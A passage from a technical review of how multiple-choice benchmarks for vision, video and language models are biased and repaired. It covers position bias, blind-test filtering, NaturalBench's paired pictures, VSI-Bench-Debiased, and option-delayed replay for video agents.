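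These gaps are larger than the effect on an ordinary score, because normal benchmarks don't put every correct answer at the same letter. If a model's accuracy differs by 8 points between its best and worst letters, moving the correct answer from the worst letter to the best in a tenth of the questions would raise its score by only 0.8 points.

### Models that write the answer key

Correct answers are more likely to be spread unevenly across the four positions now that language models write many of the questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) asked models to write four-option questions and recorded where they put the correct answer. In the visual part, five models each wrote 480 questions about 30 images, and all five clearly favoured some positions over others. Across the study's three tasks, Llama models tended to favour A, Qwen models B,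 and Gemini models B and C. Almost all the models underused D.

The study measures bias by adding up how far each letter's share of correct answers is from 25%. For Gemini 3 Pro on the images, the total was 0.55, or 55 percentage points, and a second measure indicates that all four letters were about equally far from 25%. If B and C were the favoured letters, each was correct on about 39% of the questions, and A and D on about 11% each. A model that always answered "B" would then score about 39%, close to what it would score with the uneven key in the example at the start.

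Telling the models to balance the letters reduced the bias and almost eliminated it for Gemini 3 Pro on the visual task, but smaller models often failed to follow the instruction. Removing the letters from the options didn't solve the problem, and in the task on school subjects it made nine of ten models put the correct answer first more often.

A simpler solution is for the benchmark designer to shuffle the options with a program after the model has written them. This works whatever order the model put them in.

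### Why strong models' scores hardly move

The order of the options often seems to have little effect on the accuracy of recent strong models. Shuffling or renumbering the options changed Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy by no more than 1.3 points on any of the six video benchmarks that Piercy and colleagues used. This result is compatible with the large biases described above, for two reasons.

First, a highly accurate model has few uncertain items on which position bias could affect its answer. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a text-only experiment by a researcher named Tamba, who tried every answer order on four models. Position bias was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors to reveal it.

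Second, when correct answers are spread evenly across positions, shuffling the options barely changes average accuracy, even for a biased model, as LLaVA's results show. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna had a strong position bias on an image-location test, yet its accuracy was only 1.1 to 1.5 points higher in the original order than after shuffling. Earlier exposure to the original order could also explain that small difference. In *EGOSTREAM* (2026), a four-option video benchmark, the first option was chosen 32% of the time and each of the others 22% or 23%, but shuffling did not change the ranking.

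Comparing answers item by item reveals more, but the changes can be misread. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a text-only study of law school admission questions with five options, found that shuffling the options changed 0.5% to 6.2% of the results for leading models and 25% to 30% for small ones. Gains and losses were about equal, which the paper cites as evidence of random answering. But a model that always chose "A" when unsure would show the same balance. The paper also checked how often the models chose each letter, which is better evidence, and found no significant preference.

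Some models' scores do change when the options are reordered. On six-option items about video and sound, *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) found that shuffling the options changed the scores of five of eight open models by two points or less, but lowered Qwen3-Omni's by 11.2 points. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reordered the options in items from BLINK, a visual benchmark, in cases where a smaller model had beaten a larger one. Reversing the options in a jigsaw task cut one smaller model's advantage from 30 to 9 on the study's measure. The smaller model did not fall behind the larger one in any of the cases.

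Random variation can look like position bias. In *FRAMEEVIDENCE*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 on 288 four-option questions about where objects are in a scene. It scored 45.5% with the options in their first order and 18.8% under circular scoring. When they ran the first order again, accuracy was 45.1%, but 46.5% of the answers had changed.

The model answered 28.5% of the items correctly in both runs when the options stayed in the same order, and between 28.1% and 31.3% when the second run rotated them. Rotating the options therefore lowered the score no more than repeating the question did, so the low circular score is not evidence of position bias in this model. Circular scoring, like TemporalBench's multiple binary accuracy, takes away credit for any instability in a model's answers.

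The same control can also show a real effect. In *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, Grok 4's scores on one small test varied more when the answer order changed than when it stayed the same.

### Choosing a method

On a large benchmark, an answer key that uses each letter equally often, or one random shuffle of the options, is enough to keep a model's preference for one letter from biasing its average score. If a program places the correct options at random, a model that picks "A" whenever it is unsure has the same expected score as one that guesses evenly, and both scores vary by the same amount from chance. If the model is unsure on 40% of the items, the standard deviation is 0.9 points on 1,000 items and 2.7 points on 100.

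That makes a single order risky for small benchmarks, for categories within a large one, and for comparing models whose scores are a point or two apart. Using several random orders will average out a fixed preference for A, but repeating the same order won't, because the same items benefit each time. All the models should receive the same orders, and one order should be repeated to show how much the answers vary when the order stays the same.

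Full rotation is worth the extra model runs when the result for each item matters, for example when researchers use a model to decide which items to discard. It is also the cleanest way to measure position bias, because each option appears once at each letter. A model that always chose by content would therefore pick each letter equally often, whether or not its answers were right.

*Jako Tako or Fluent?* still scores its multiple-choice items by MMBench's strict rule, partly because testing four rotations takes much less computation than testing all 24 orders. Benchmarks that use this rule should also report the average over the rotations, because the strict score alone can't distinguish a model that favors option A from one that answers inconsistently without favoring a position.

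## VSI-Bench and NaturalBench: repairing items that need no picture

When correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, a model gains nothing by always choosing one letter, but it can still answer some items without the picture. Designers have mainly either removed such items, as in MMStar and VSI-Bench-Debiased, or asked every question about two pictures that have different correct answers, as in NaturalBench.

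### MMStar's filter

The blind test is the usual way to find items to remove. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, a benchmark selected from 22,401 items in six older ones. Some of the older questions contained their own answer, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Others needed only general knowledge, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?"

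The designers gave the questions and options to eight text-only language models and kept the items that at most two answered correctly. This left 11,607 items, from which three experts chose 1,500. MMMU-Pro later used a similar filter with four models.

A filter like this also discards sound items. If eight models guess independently on a four-option item, three or more of them will be right 32% of the time, and the item will be removed. The models will have guessed worse than chance, on average, on the items that remain, so repeating the same guesses there would score about 16% instead of 25%.

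The designers tested 22 text-only models on the finished benchmark, including the eight used in the filter. The best scored 26.4%, against 24.6% for random choice. The eight filter models averaged 19.4% and the other fourteen 20.2%, so the low scores are not just a result of the filtering. Both averages are below chance, and Qwen-7B scored only 7.2%, probably because some models refuse to answer questions about a picture they can't see and get no credit for refusing.

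### Patterns that only training reveals

The questions in VSI-Bench are about sizes, distances, directions and counts in videos of indoor scenes. Of the 5,130 questions, 2,490 are multiple-choice and 2,640 have numerical answers. Most of the questions come from templates, and their answers follow patterns. The answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. The dishwashers average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model that has learned the average can estimate a dishwasher's size without the video.

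CV-Bench, the image benchmark used earlier to test training on hard negatives, has similar patterns. Some of its questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. The answer is books in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and it is never a bookcase in the 42 that include one.

An ordinary blind test misses most of this because the model hasn't been trained on similar questions, from which it could learn that 2 is usually right. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made by applying VSI-Bench's templates to other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it.

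Brown and colleagues therefore recommend that designers look for such patterns before releasing a benchmark. Their test-set stress test works as follows.

1. Split the test set at random into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers of four parts, without any images or videos.
3. Score the model on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until every part has been the fifth part once.

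Every item gets a bias score from a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice item, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For a numeric item, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The average over all items is the benchmark's stress-test score. Comparing it with the same model's score before training separates what the model already knew from what it learned from the other items.

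| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change in points | GPT-4o's blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, multiple-choice | 25.5% | 39.1% | +13.6 | 34.0% |
| VSI-Bench, numeric | 24.0% | 46.0% | +21.9 | not tested |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| VideoMME | 29.2% | 33.4% | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% | +5.4 | not tested |
| MMMU, multiple-choice | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 | 52.3% |

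The numeric row uses a different scale because numeric answers can earn partial credit. CV-Bench starts high because many of its questions have few options, which puts chance accuracy at 41.8%.

Training adds 13.6 points to the model's score on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice items but only 5.4 on MMStar, so VSI-Bench's items have much more in common that a model can exploit. A blind test without training would make the two benchmarks look equally sound, because the model starts with about the same score on both, close to chance.

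On MMMU, by contrast, GPT-4o correctly answers more than half of the multiple-choice items without the figure, yet training on the other items hardly helps Qwen2-7B when the gain is measured in probability. The blind success there probably comes from knowledge that models already have. However, training added 5.4 points on MMMU too when the gain was measured in accuracy.

The stress test shows only what a model could learn, because the probe trains on answers that a model under evaluation should never see. A random split also puts questions about the same scene in both the training and test sets. When Brown and colleagues kept each scene's questions together, the combined gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of the patterns hold across scenes.

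### Removing the predictable items

To repair VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues wrote a filter for each question type. The filters use answer statistics, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 questions (55% of the multiple-choice items and 53% of the numeric ones). The remaining 2,362 form VSI-Bench-Debiased. The scores below combine the two formats.

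| Model | Original, with video | Original, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.7% | 25.9% | 31.3% | 20.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned | 57.1% | 44.7% | 48.7% | 32.0% |
| Cambrian-S | 66.1% | 46.9% | 58.3% | 32.3% |

The fine-tuned model lost 12.7 points without the video and 8.4 with it, so the gap between its two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average. For Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, the gap widened from 19.2 to 26.0. Five other models, including LLaVA-Video-7B without the fine-tuning, started with much lower blind scores, and their gaps changed by no more than 2.2 points. The pruning mainly affects models that had learned the patterns, as one would hope.

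The repair is incomplete. Without the video, the fine-tuned model still scores 11.7 points higher on the pruned questions than it did before fine-tuning. Pruning can also create new patterns. If a filter removes every dishwasher of typical size, the rest are all unusual, and a model could learn to avoid the average. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not rerun the stress test on the pruned set.

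The filters also changed the mix of questions. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so a score on the pruned set is not comparable with a score on the original.

Hand-written filters need a designer who understands the templates. An automatic method, which repeatedly removed the items with the highest bias scores within each question type, widened the fine-tuned model's gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. That is better than random removal but not as good as the filters. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with Llama-3-8B as the probe, only 60% of the 1,000 most suspicious questions remained in the top 1,000. A high bias score is therefore a good reason to review an item before deciding whether to delete it.

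### A second picture for every question

Pruning removes only the patterns that somebody has found. *NaturalBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark in which blind answers don't help, whatever their source. Each group has two similar pictures and two questions, and the correct answer to each question differs between the pictures. Here is a hypothetical group:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
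| "Is the dog eating?" | yes | no |
| "Are the dog's eyes closed?" | no | yes |

A model that can't see the photographs might guess that a dog beside a bowl is eating with its eyes open. It would then answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second for both photographs, getting both answers right for photograph 1 and both wrong for photograph 2. Remembering the questions from training would not help either, because each question appears once with each answer.

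NaturalBench reports ordinary accuracy and three stricter scores.

| Score | What earns credit | Chance level | The blind model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy | one correct answer | 50% | 50% |
| question score | the same question right for both pictures | 25% | 0% |
| image score | both questions right for the same picture | 25% | 50% |
| group score | all four answers right | 6.25% | 0% |

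The question score shows when a model ignores the picture. The image score can't, because the blind model gets twice the chance level on it, but it does show when a model ignores the question.

The designers took the pictures from pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP and a similar model confused with each other. ChatGPT then wrote questions from each pair's captions, and the designers kept an item only if two annotators agreed on the correct answer. The English part has 5,800 yes-or-no items and 1,800 two-option multiple-choice items.

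The last column of the next table, calculated from the published scores, is the share of questions for which a model gave the same answer for both pictures. Each question has two possible answers, and the correct one differs between the two pictures, so a model that is right for only one picture must have given the same answer for both. The share of such questions is twice the difference between accuracy and the question score.

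| | Accuracy | Question score | Group score | Same answer for both pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% | 59% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9% | 61.3% | 36.9% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 31% |
| o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 25% |
| people | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 6% |

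LLaVA-1.5-13B repeats its answer more often than a random guesser would, which suggests a strong preference for certain answers. Even o3 repeats its answer on a quarter of the questions. The newest models with published scores here, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, date from 2025, so the table is little help in judging the best models of late 2026.

Like TemporalBench's all-or-nothing score, the group score makes the gap between models and people look larger than it is. On group score, o3 is 37 points below people, but on accuracy it is only 11 points below. A model with o3's 86.1% accuracy and independent errors would get all four answers right in 55% of the groups, which is almost exactly o3's group score.

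A picture can affect a model's preference without changing its answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% for photograph 1 and 70% for photograph 2. It says "yes" both times, although it correctly rates "yes" as less likely for photograph 2. To measure this effect, the designers shifted the threshold between the two answers in each group so that the model had to answer differently for the two pictures. With this change, LLaVA-1.5-13B's question score rose from 38.6% to 86.2%, and GPT-4o's from 65.0% to 94.0%.

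Part of this rise comes from a higher chance level, because a model that has to give two different answers is right by luck half the time. Corrected for chance, LLaVA's score still rises from 18% to 72%. The adjusted score is useful only for diagnosis, since computing it requires knowing which pictures belong together.

In a test much like the stress test, the designers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on half of each benchmark's questions and answers, without pictures, and tested it on the other half. It scored well above chance on six earlier benchmarks, but its group score on NaturalBench did not exceed chance. They found that some answers are correct more often than others even in MMStar, where "Yes" is correct three times as often as "No" and "Sad" three times as often as "Happy".

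The same design could work with four options. Two pictures would share a question and its options but have different correct answers. A blind model that always gives the same answer could be right for at most one picture, and a random guesser would be right for both 6.25% of the time. The main difficulty is finding the second picture, which is much easier for a photograph of a dog than for a diagram from an engineering exam.

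### Subtracting the text-only preference

Roh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BUZZY*, leave the items alone and correct the model's answers instead. Their method runs each item twice, once with the image and once without it. It then takes the logits of each option and computes

corrected logit = logit with the image − 0.5 × logit without it.

The option with the highest corrected logit becomes the answer. Suppose the photograph shows a cat beside the food bowl, but the model's prior favors a dog.

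| | a beagle | a cat | a goat | a parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with the image | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| without the image | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| corrected | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.4 |

The image favours the cat more than the text does, and the correction changes the answer from "a beagle" to "a cat".

Roh and colleagues tested five open models on five benchmarks, including MMStar and MMBench. With their correction, average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 57.8%. Every model improved on average, though not on every benchmark. The correction by Atabuzzaman and colleagues, which subtracts a preference for certain answer letters, averaged 54.2% on the same tests. On these benchmarks, then, expectations about content seem to lower accuracy more than letter preferences do.

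The text-only preference is often right, so subtracting too much of it lowers accuracy. Average accuracy fell to 55.6% with a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The method also needs access to the logits, and the experiments required models to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. It can help people who use models, but it doesn't repair benchmarks, because items that a model can answer without the picture remain just as easy to answer that way.

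### Sorting items by what they require

To repair a benchmark, a designer needs to know which items are faulty. Zhang and colleagues, whose 3,000 human-labelled items were used earlier to check labels based on model answers, run every item under four conditions. The model receives the image, question and options; the image and options; the question and options; or the options alone.

The items fall into four types. For the human labels, five people answered each item from the image and options, and five from the question and options. If most people answer correctly both ways, the item is redundant. If they answer correctly only with the image or only with the question, that input dominates. If they fail both ways but people can answer the complete item, it needs both inputs.

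One redundant item asks for the capital of Wyoming and shows a map that highlights the state the question already names. Another asks which object has a green blanket on its back, with the options "bicycle", "car", "horse" and "building". Only a horse would plausibly have a blanket on its back, and horses also dominate the photograph. Neither item requires combining the image with the question.

For the automatic diagnosis, the researchers fit a statistical model to the answers of 14 multimodal models. The statistical model estimates how likely an average multimodal model is to answer the item correctly under each condition. For example, the estimates might be 25% with the options alone, 35% with the options and image, 40% with the options and question, and 90% with all three.

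| Type | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| redundant | the lower of 35% and 40%, minus 25% | 10 points |
| image dominates | 35% minus the higher of 40% and 25% | −5 points |
| question dominates | 40% minus the higher of 35% and 25% | 5 points |
| needs both | 90% minus the higher of 35% and 40% | 50 points |

The last result is by far the largest, so the item needs both inputs. The method also estimates from the item itself how the image and the text each relate to the answer. This estimate makes the results more stable when only a few models are available.

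The next best method matched the human labels on 55.8% of the items, compared with 61.3% for this one. Even so, nearly four in ten of this method's labels are wrong or at least disputed. The human labels are also somewhat noisy, because when five people guess on a four-option item, three or more of them will be right about 10% of the time.

### What a correct blind answer proves

When a model answers correctly without the picture, either the text was enough or the model made a lucky guess. The correct answer alone does not show whether the model used a shortcut, knowledge or memory, and each of these needs a different repair.

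Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *VMMU*, investigated the causes using 2,548 multiple-choice questions from Vietnamese school exams, driving tests and IQ tests. They meant every question to require its picture, although a later check found 185 that people could answer from the text alone. Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.92% when given the question as text with the picture, and 64.01% without the picture. Five leading models averaged 51.47% without the picture, about twice the chance level of 25.92%.

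The researchers then sorted Gemini's blind responses by the reasoning the model gave.

| Type of response | Share of responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| elimination or subject knowledge | 77.8% | 67.7% |
| claimed to remember the question | 9.9% | 54.2% |
| picture not needed | 7.3% | 94.1% |
| random guess | 4.7% | 25.2% |

About four-fifths of the correct answers come from elimination and knowledge. Dang and colleagues could match only 56 of the 253 questions that Gemini's output described as remembered to the original exam. Removing those 56 changed the five models' average score by 0.06 points. The researchers conclude that blind accuracy on VMMU reflects ordinary exam technique, not contamination from questions seen in training.

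Elimination and knowledge plausibly explain most of the score, but the evidence does not rule out memory. The check covers only questions that the model's response described as remembered, and a model may reproduce a memorized answer with a sensible argument and no mention of memory. Stated reasons are not always reliable either. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 36.3% of the items where its response looked like a random guess, which is well above chance, so luck alone cannot explain those answers.

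The same knowledge can also mislead a model when the picture is present. On average across the five models, 42% of the errors made with the picture repeated the wrong answer given without it. Some of these distractors may be plausible either way, but in many cases the model probably relied on that knowledge and overlooked the picture.

### Why the two scores cannot be subtracted

Subtracting the blind score from the ordinary score does not measure a model's visual ability, and a hypothetical test with four items shows why.

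| Item | Either model, without the picture | Model A, with the picture | Model B, with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | right | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right |

Both models score 50% without the picture and 75% with it, a gain of 25 percentage points. But with the picture, model A gained one correct answer, while model B gained two and lost one.

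Even for model A alone, the 25% is hard to interpret, because different behavior can produce the same scores. The model may have read the picture correctly only on item 3 and relied on the text for items 1 and 2. Or it may have read all three pictures correctly, in which case its visual ability on this test is 75%.

The real VMMU scores leave the same uncertainty. Gemini 3 Pro's scores with and without the picture differ by 24 points, and together they imply that it answered between 52% and 64% of the items correctly both times. For those items, we can't tell from the scores whether it used the picture when it had one.

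Subtracting the blind score from the ordinary score also penalises knowledge. If a model learns more chemistry but its vision stays the same, its blind score may rise more than its ordinary score, which is already high. The difference then shrinks, as if the model had become worse at reading pictures.

Refusals distort the difference in the other direction. MMStar uses this subtraction as a measure called multi-modal gain. GPT-4V with low-resolution images scored 46.1% on MMStar and had a gain of 32.6 points. InternLM-XComposer2 scored higher, at 55.4%, but had a gain of only 28.1 points. GPT-4V's gain was larger because its blind score was 13.5%, about eleven points below chance. If it had guessed at chance level, its gain would have been 21.5 points.

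A related measure, multi-modal leakage, has the same problem. It is a multimodal model's blind score minus the score of the text-only model it was built on. Its designers treat a positive result as a sign that benchmark items leaked into the visual training data. Monkey-Chat had the highest leakage on MMStar, 17.6 points, but only because its text-only base model, Qwen-7B, scored 7.2%. Monkey-Chat's own blind score was 24.8%, which is chance level.

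*MIRAGE* (2026) divides the blind score by the ordinary score instead. For every pair of model and benchmark in the study, blind accuracy was larger than the accuracy the images added. That would also be true of a model that guesses at 25% without the picture and scores 45% with it, so the result is less serious than it sounds. Correcting both scores for chance would remove that problem, but a ratio still can't distinguish the two versions of model A.

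Without running the models again, researchers could match the two runs item by item and report how many items a model answered correctly in both runs, only with the picture, only without it, and in neither. These counts would distinguish model A from model B. To find out whether a model used the picture on items it can also answer blind, researchers would have to change the picture so that a different option becomes correct, as NaturalBench does, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

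## Six video benchmarks: withholding the video or the options

Piercy and colleagues ran two tests on the same questions from six video benchmarks. One was a blind test, which withholds the video but keeps the options. The other withheld the options, which measures how much the list of answers adds to a score. The six benchmarks include NExT-QA, whose distractors Zhang, Li and Fernando replaced, and LVBench, the only one with four options on every item.

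Gemini 3.6 Flash answered the questions directly from the video. Three agents also answered them. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly calls tools, such as ones that find a moment or inspect some frames, before it answers. Two of the agents are public. The one from *Deep Video Discovery* (2025) relies on captions of the video, while the one from *Active Video Perception* (2025) doesn't. The third, Gaia, is proprietary, and the researchers don't disclose how it works.

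All three researchers list OnDeck AI as their affiliation. The company sells video analysis built on vision-language models, and Dyanatkar is a co-founder, according to its Y Combinator profile, *OnDeck AI*. The Gaia results need more caution than the rest because the company has a commercial interest in how well agents do and outsiders can't repeat the Gaia runs. The public agents scored within three points of their developers' published results where the two could be compared.

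### Without the video

The table shows Gemini's accuracy when it answered directly.

| Benchmark | Chance | Best text-only rule | No video | Video, question and options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 74.7% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 82.6% |
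| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 68.2% |

The five text-only rules use no model. Each picks a different option: the longest, the shortest, the one that shares the most words with the question, the one least like the others, or the one most like the others (the central option). For each benchmark, the table gives the score of whichever rule did best, which slightly overstates how well a rule chosen in advance would do. Perception Test has only 454 items, so luck alone could put the best of five rules about two points above chance.

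Without the video, Gemini kept an average of 29% of its above-chance accuracy, ranging from 12% on Perception Test to about 45% on EgoSchema. On LVBench, it kept 26%. Piercy and colleagues also report that about half of the accuracy remains without the video, but that figure includes lucky guesses.

Blind accuracy comes partly from questions that models can answer using outside knowledge or clues in the options. An LVBench question asks which floor the Tokyo observation deck Shibuya Sky is on, which a model could have learned from a guidebook. An EgoSchema question asks which two materials someone used to stir paint, and only one of the five options names two.

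Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude questions from *LVBench* that models could answer without the video. They gave every question to GLM-4 and GPT-4 without the video and removed those that both got right. They later tested three newer models without any frames, and all three scored close to chance. Gemini 3.6 Flash is newer still. It may know more, or its training data may have included the questions, which have been public since 2024. The instructions may also matter, because LVBench's standard prompt tells the model to give a letter without any explanation.

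Reordering the options left Gemini's LVBench score at 84.2%, as expected of a strong model, even one with some position bias. Gemini scored 24.4% in the audit's "no question" condition, but that condition also hides the options, so the result can't support the claim by Piercy and colleagues that removing the question eliminates most of the blind advantage. Gemini's score with the video and the options but no question is unknown.

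The scoring program can affect accuracy more than any of these changes. On one blind run of QBench-Video, the benchmark's own program scored Gemini at 17.3%, while a program that accepts more answer formats scored the same answers at 50.8%. Gemini had put the letter in parentheses on 562 of the 868 items, and the official program accepts only a bare letter. Anyone who relied on the official score would have concluded that blind guessing did not work on these items.

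### Wrong keys in LVBench

One LVBench question asks which words appear on the screen after a certain scene. Options A and D both read "RACE TO RESCUE", but only D is scored as correct. To find out how common such faults are, Piercy and colleagues had an outside company relabel all 1,549 questions. Its 34 annotators wrote their own answer to each question and noted the part of the video that supported it. They then saw the published answer key and chose an option if one matched their answer.

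The company dropped 19 items as unanswerable and changed the correct answer on 313 of the other 1,530, or 20.5%. It also changed distractors on 356 items and the question on 137.

Only 94 of the 313 changes, 6% of the items, moved the key to a different original option. In the other 219, the new correct answer has rewritten text, and many of these changes may be small. The changes therefore don't show that a fifth of the old keys pointed to the wrong option. Wang and colleagues measured a human accuracy of 94.4% with the published keys, which would be hard to explain if 20% of them were plainly wrong. However, the annotators saw the old key before they made their final choice, which may have led them to accept some doubtful keys.

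| | Published keys | Corrected keys |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no video | 40.7% | 41.8% |
| Gemini, with video | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| Gaia, with video | 82.2% | 86.3% |

Both columns cover the 1,530 answerable items. The blind score barely moves, so faulty keys don't explain that score. Gaia gains four points and overtakes Gemini, which gains less than one. Piercy and colleagues say they relabelled the items to assess LVBench's keys, not to show which system is better. Their caution is sensible because their own company's researchers commissioned the new keys, but they have released the annotations for others to check.

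### The same questions without the options

To test free answers, the researchers removed the options and used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, as judges. Each judge received the question, the tested model's answer and the text of the correct option, and rated the answer from 0 to 100. An answer counted as correct if it scored at least 80, which the instructions describe as "mostly correct".

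The last column comes from a different procedure, in which a language model matched each free answer to the option closest in meaning. If it found no reasonable match, the answer counted as wrong.

| Gemini, with video | Multiple choice | Free answer, Claude as judge | Free answer, GPT as judge | Free answer matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 63.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% |
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% |
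| LVBench | 84.1% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| QBench-Video | 74.7% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| Perception Test | 82.6% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 49.3% |

On LVBench, Gemini loses 20 or 28 points when the options are withheld, depending on the judge. Random guessing accounts for part of this drop. If Gemini could produce 63.8% of the answers without options and guessed evenly among the four options on the rest, it would score 63.8 + 36.2/4 = 72.9% on multiple choice, which is 11 points below its actual score of 84.1%. With the other judge's 56.0%, the same calculation gives 67.0%, which is 17 points below.

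Hints from the options can explain some of these remaining points. An LVBench question asks which instruments are on the stage before the actors arrive, and the options are a harp, a bass, a drum kit and a piano. A model that has detected something round and shiny can choose the drum kit, although it might not have named one without the options.

Strict judging also widens the gap. On EgoSchema, the average rating from both judges was 58, which means that many answers earned partial credit but fell short of 80. EgoSchema asks for summaries of what someone did, and two correct summaries of the same video could differ in wording and detail. The judges can't see the video, so they may treat a true detail as invented if the reference answer leaves it out.

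The gap between multiple-choice and free-answer scores depends heavily on the pass mark. On average over all the benchmarks, systems and judges, scores were 29 points higher on multiple choice than on free answers. The gap would have been 13 points with a pass mark of 50 and 42 points with a pass mark of 90.

The third cause is that some questions are too vague without their options. One LVBench item reads "All of the drummers ____", and the correct option is "Play synchronously most of the time". "Sit around one huge drum" could also be true, but it would be marked wrong. *CG-Bench* (2024), which introduced another long-video benchmark, reports that open-ended questions about long videos tend to be ambiguous, so correct answers can take many forms.

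Matching Gemini's free answers to the closest option raises its EgoSchema score from 22.6% or 30.2% to 73.9%, less than seven points below its multiple-choice score. Most of its free answers were evidently closer to the correct option than to any distractor, so we can learn little about Gemini's understanding of the videos from the large gap between its free-answer and multiple-choice scores on this benchmark.

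On LVBench, matching raises the score only to 67.7%. The matcher found no suitable option for 12.6% of the answers, and random guesses on those would have added about three points. That still leaves Gemini 13 points below its multiple-choice score, so the options probably help it more on LVBench than on EgoSchema. The comparison is rough because matching can also inflate the score, by giving full credit to a vague or slightly wrong answer when the other options are further off.

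### Showing the options only at the end

An agent can use the answer options to decide what to look for in the video, such as a harp and a drum kit if the options name them. It can also search the video without the options and use them only to pick its answer. Piercy and colleagues separated these two uses with a procedure they call option-delayed replay.

1. The agent receives the question without the options, searches the video and gives a free answer. A program records every step.
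2. The program restores the agent's state at the end of the search, including everything its tools returned.
3. The agent now sees the options and has to choose one, without searching any further.

In a second version, the program restores the state halfway through the search, reveals the options and lets the agent continue. The results for LVBench were as follows.

| Agent | Options from the start | Options halfway | Options at the end | Free answer matched to an option |
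|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia | 82.3% | 81.1% | 79.2% | 67.8% |
| Deep Video Discovery | 73.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 58.3% |
| Active Video Perception | 76.3% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |

For all three agents on all six benchmarks, showing the options only at the end gave a score within 3.4 points of ordinary multiple choice. This score was higher than the matched score in 17 of the 18 cases, although both come from the same search. Most of the advantage of multiple choice therefore arises when the agent picks its answer. Having the options during the search helps a little on LVBench, where Gaia and Deep Video Discovery each lost just over three points when they searched without them, more than sampling error would readily explain.

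Two controls make the result more credible. Resuming a saved search without showing the options didn't systematically change accuracy, so restarting doesn't explain the result. Scores were also slightly higher when the agents ran from scratch and saw the options only at the end.

The researchers also calculate that replay closes 79% to 100% of Gaia's gap between free answers and multiple choice. This claim is weaker because it depends on how strictly the judges mark. With a pass mark of 50 instead of 80, the low end of the range drops to 33%.

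When the options appeared halfway, the agent changed tools somewhat. Searches for clips rose from 4.0% to 10.1% of its next actions, and inspections of individual frames fell from 76.2% to 70.2%. The agent didn't stop sooner or turn to a different part of the video.

Replay ensures that the options didn't guide the search, but the agent can still use cues in them when it makes its final choice. An agent that found nothing useful can pick the only option that names two materials. An agent that saw the drum kit may just learn from the options that the question asked for an instrument and not a description of the stage. Both gain from seeing the options, and the replay score doesn't distinguish between the two. Gaia scored 38.3% on LVBench without the video, which suggests that the cues help.

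### Reasoning before or after the options appear

A text-only experiment had already varied when models see the options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 language models on 15 benchmarks. In one format, a model saw the question and options together and then reasoned step by step. In another, it reasoned about the question alone before seeing the options and choosing a letter.

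Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they had to answer freely. Picking the option nearest to a wrong calculated result explains only part of this gap. Reasoning models, which always think at length before answering, did this on about 23% of the questions they got right with the options and wrong without them. Some of the gap may also come from the marking, since a program compared the free answers with the key and could have rejected correct answers that were worded unusually.

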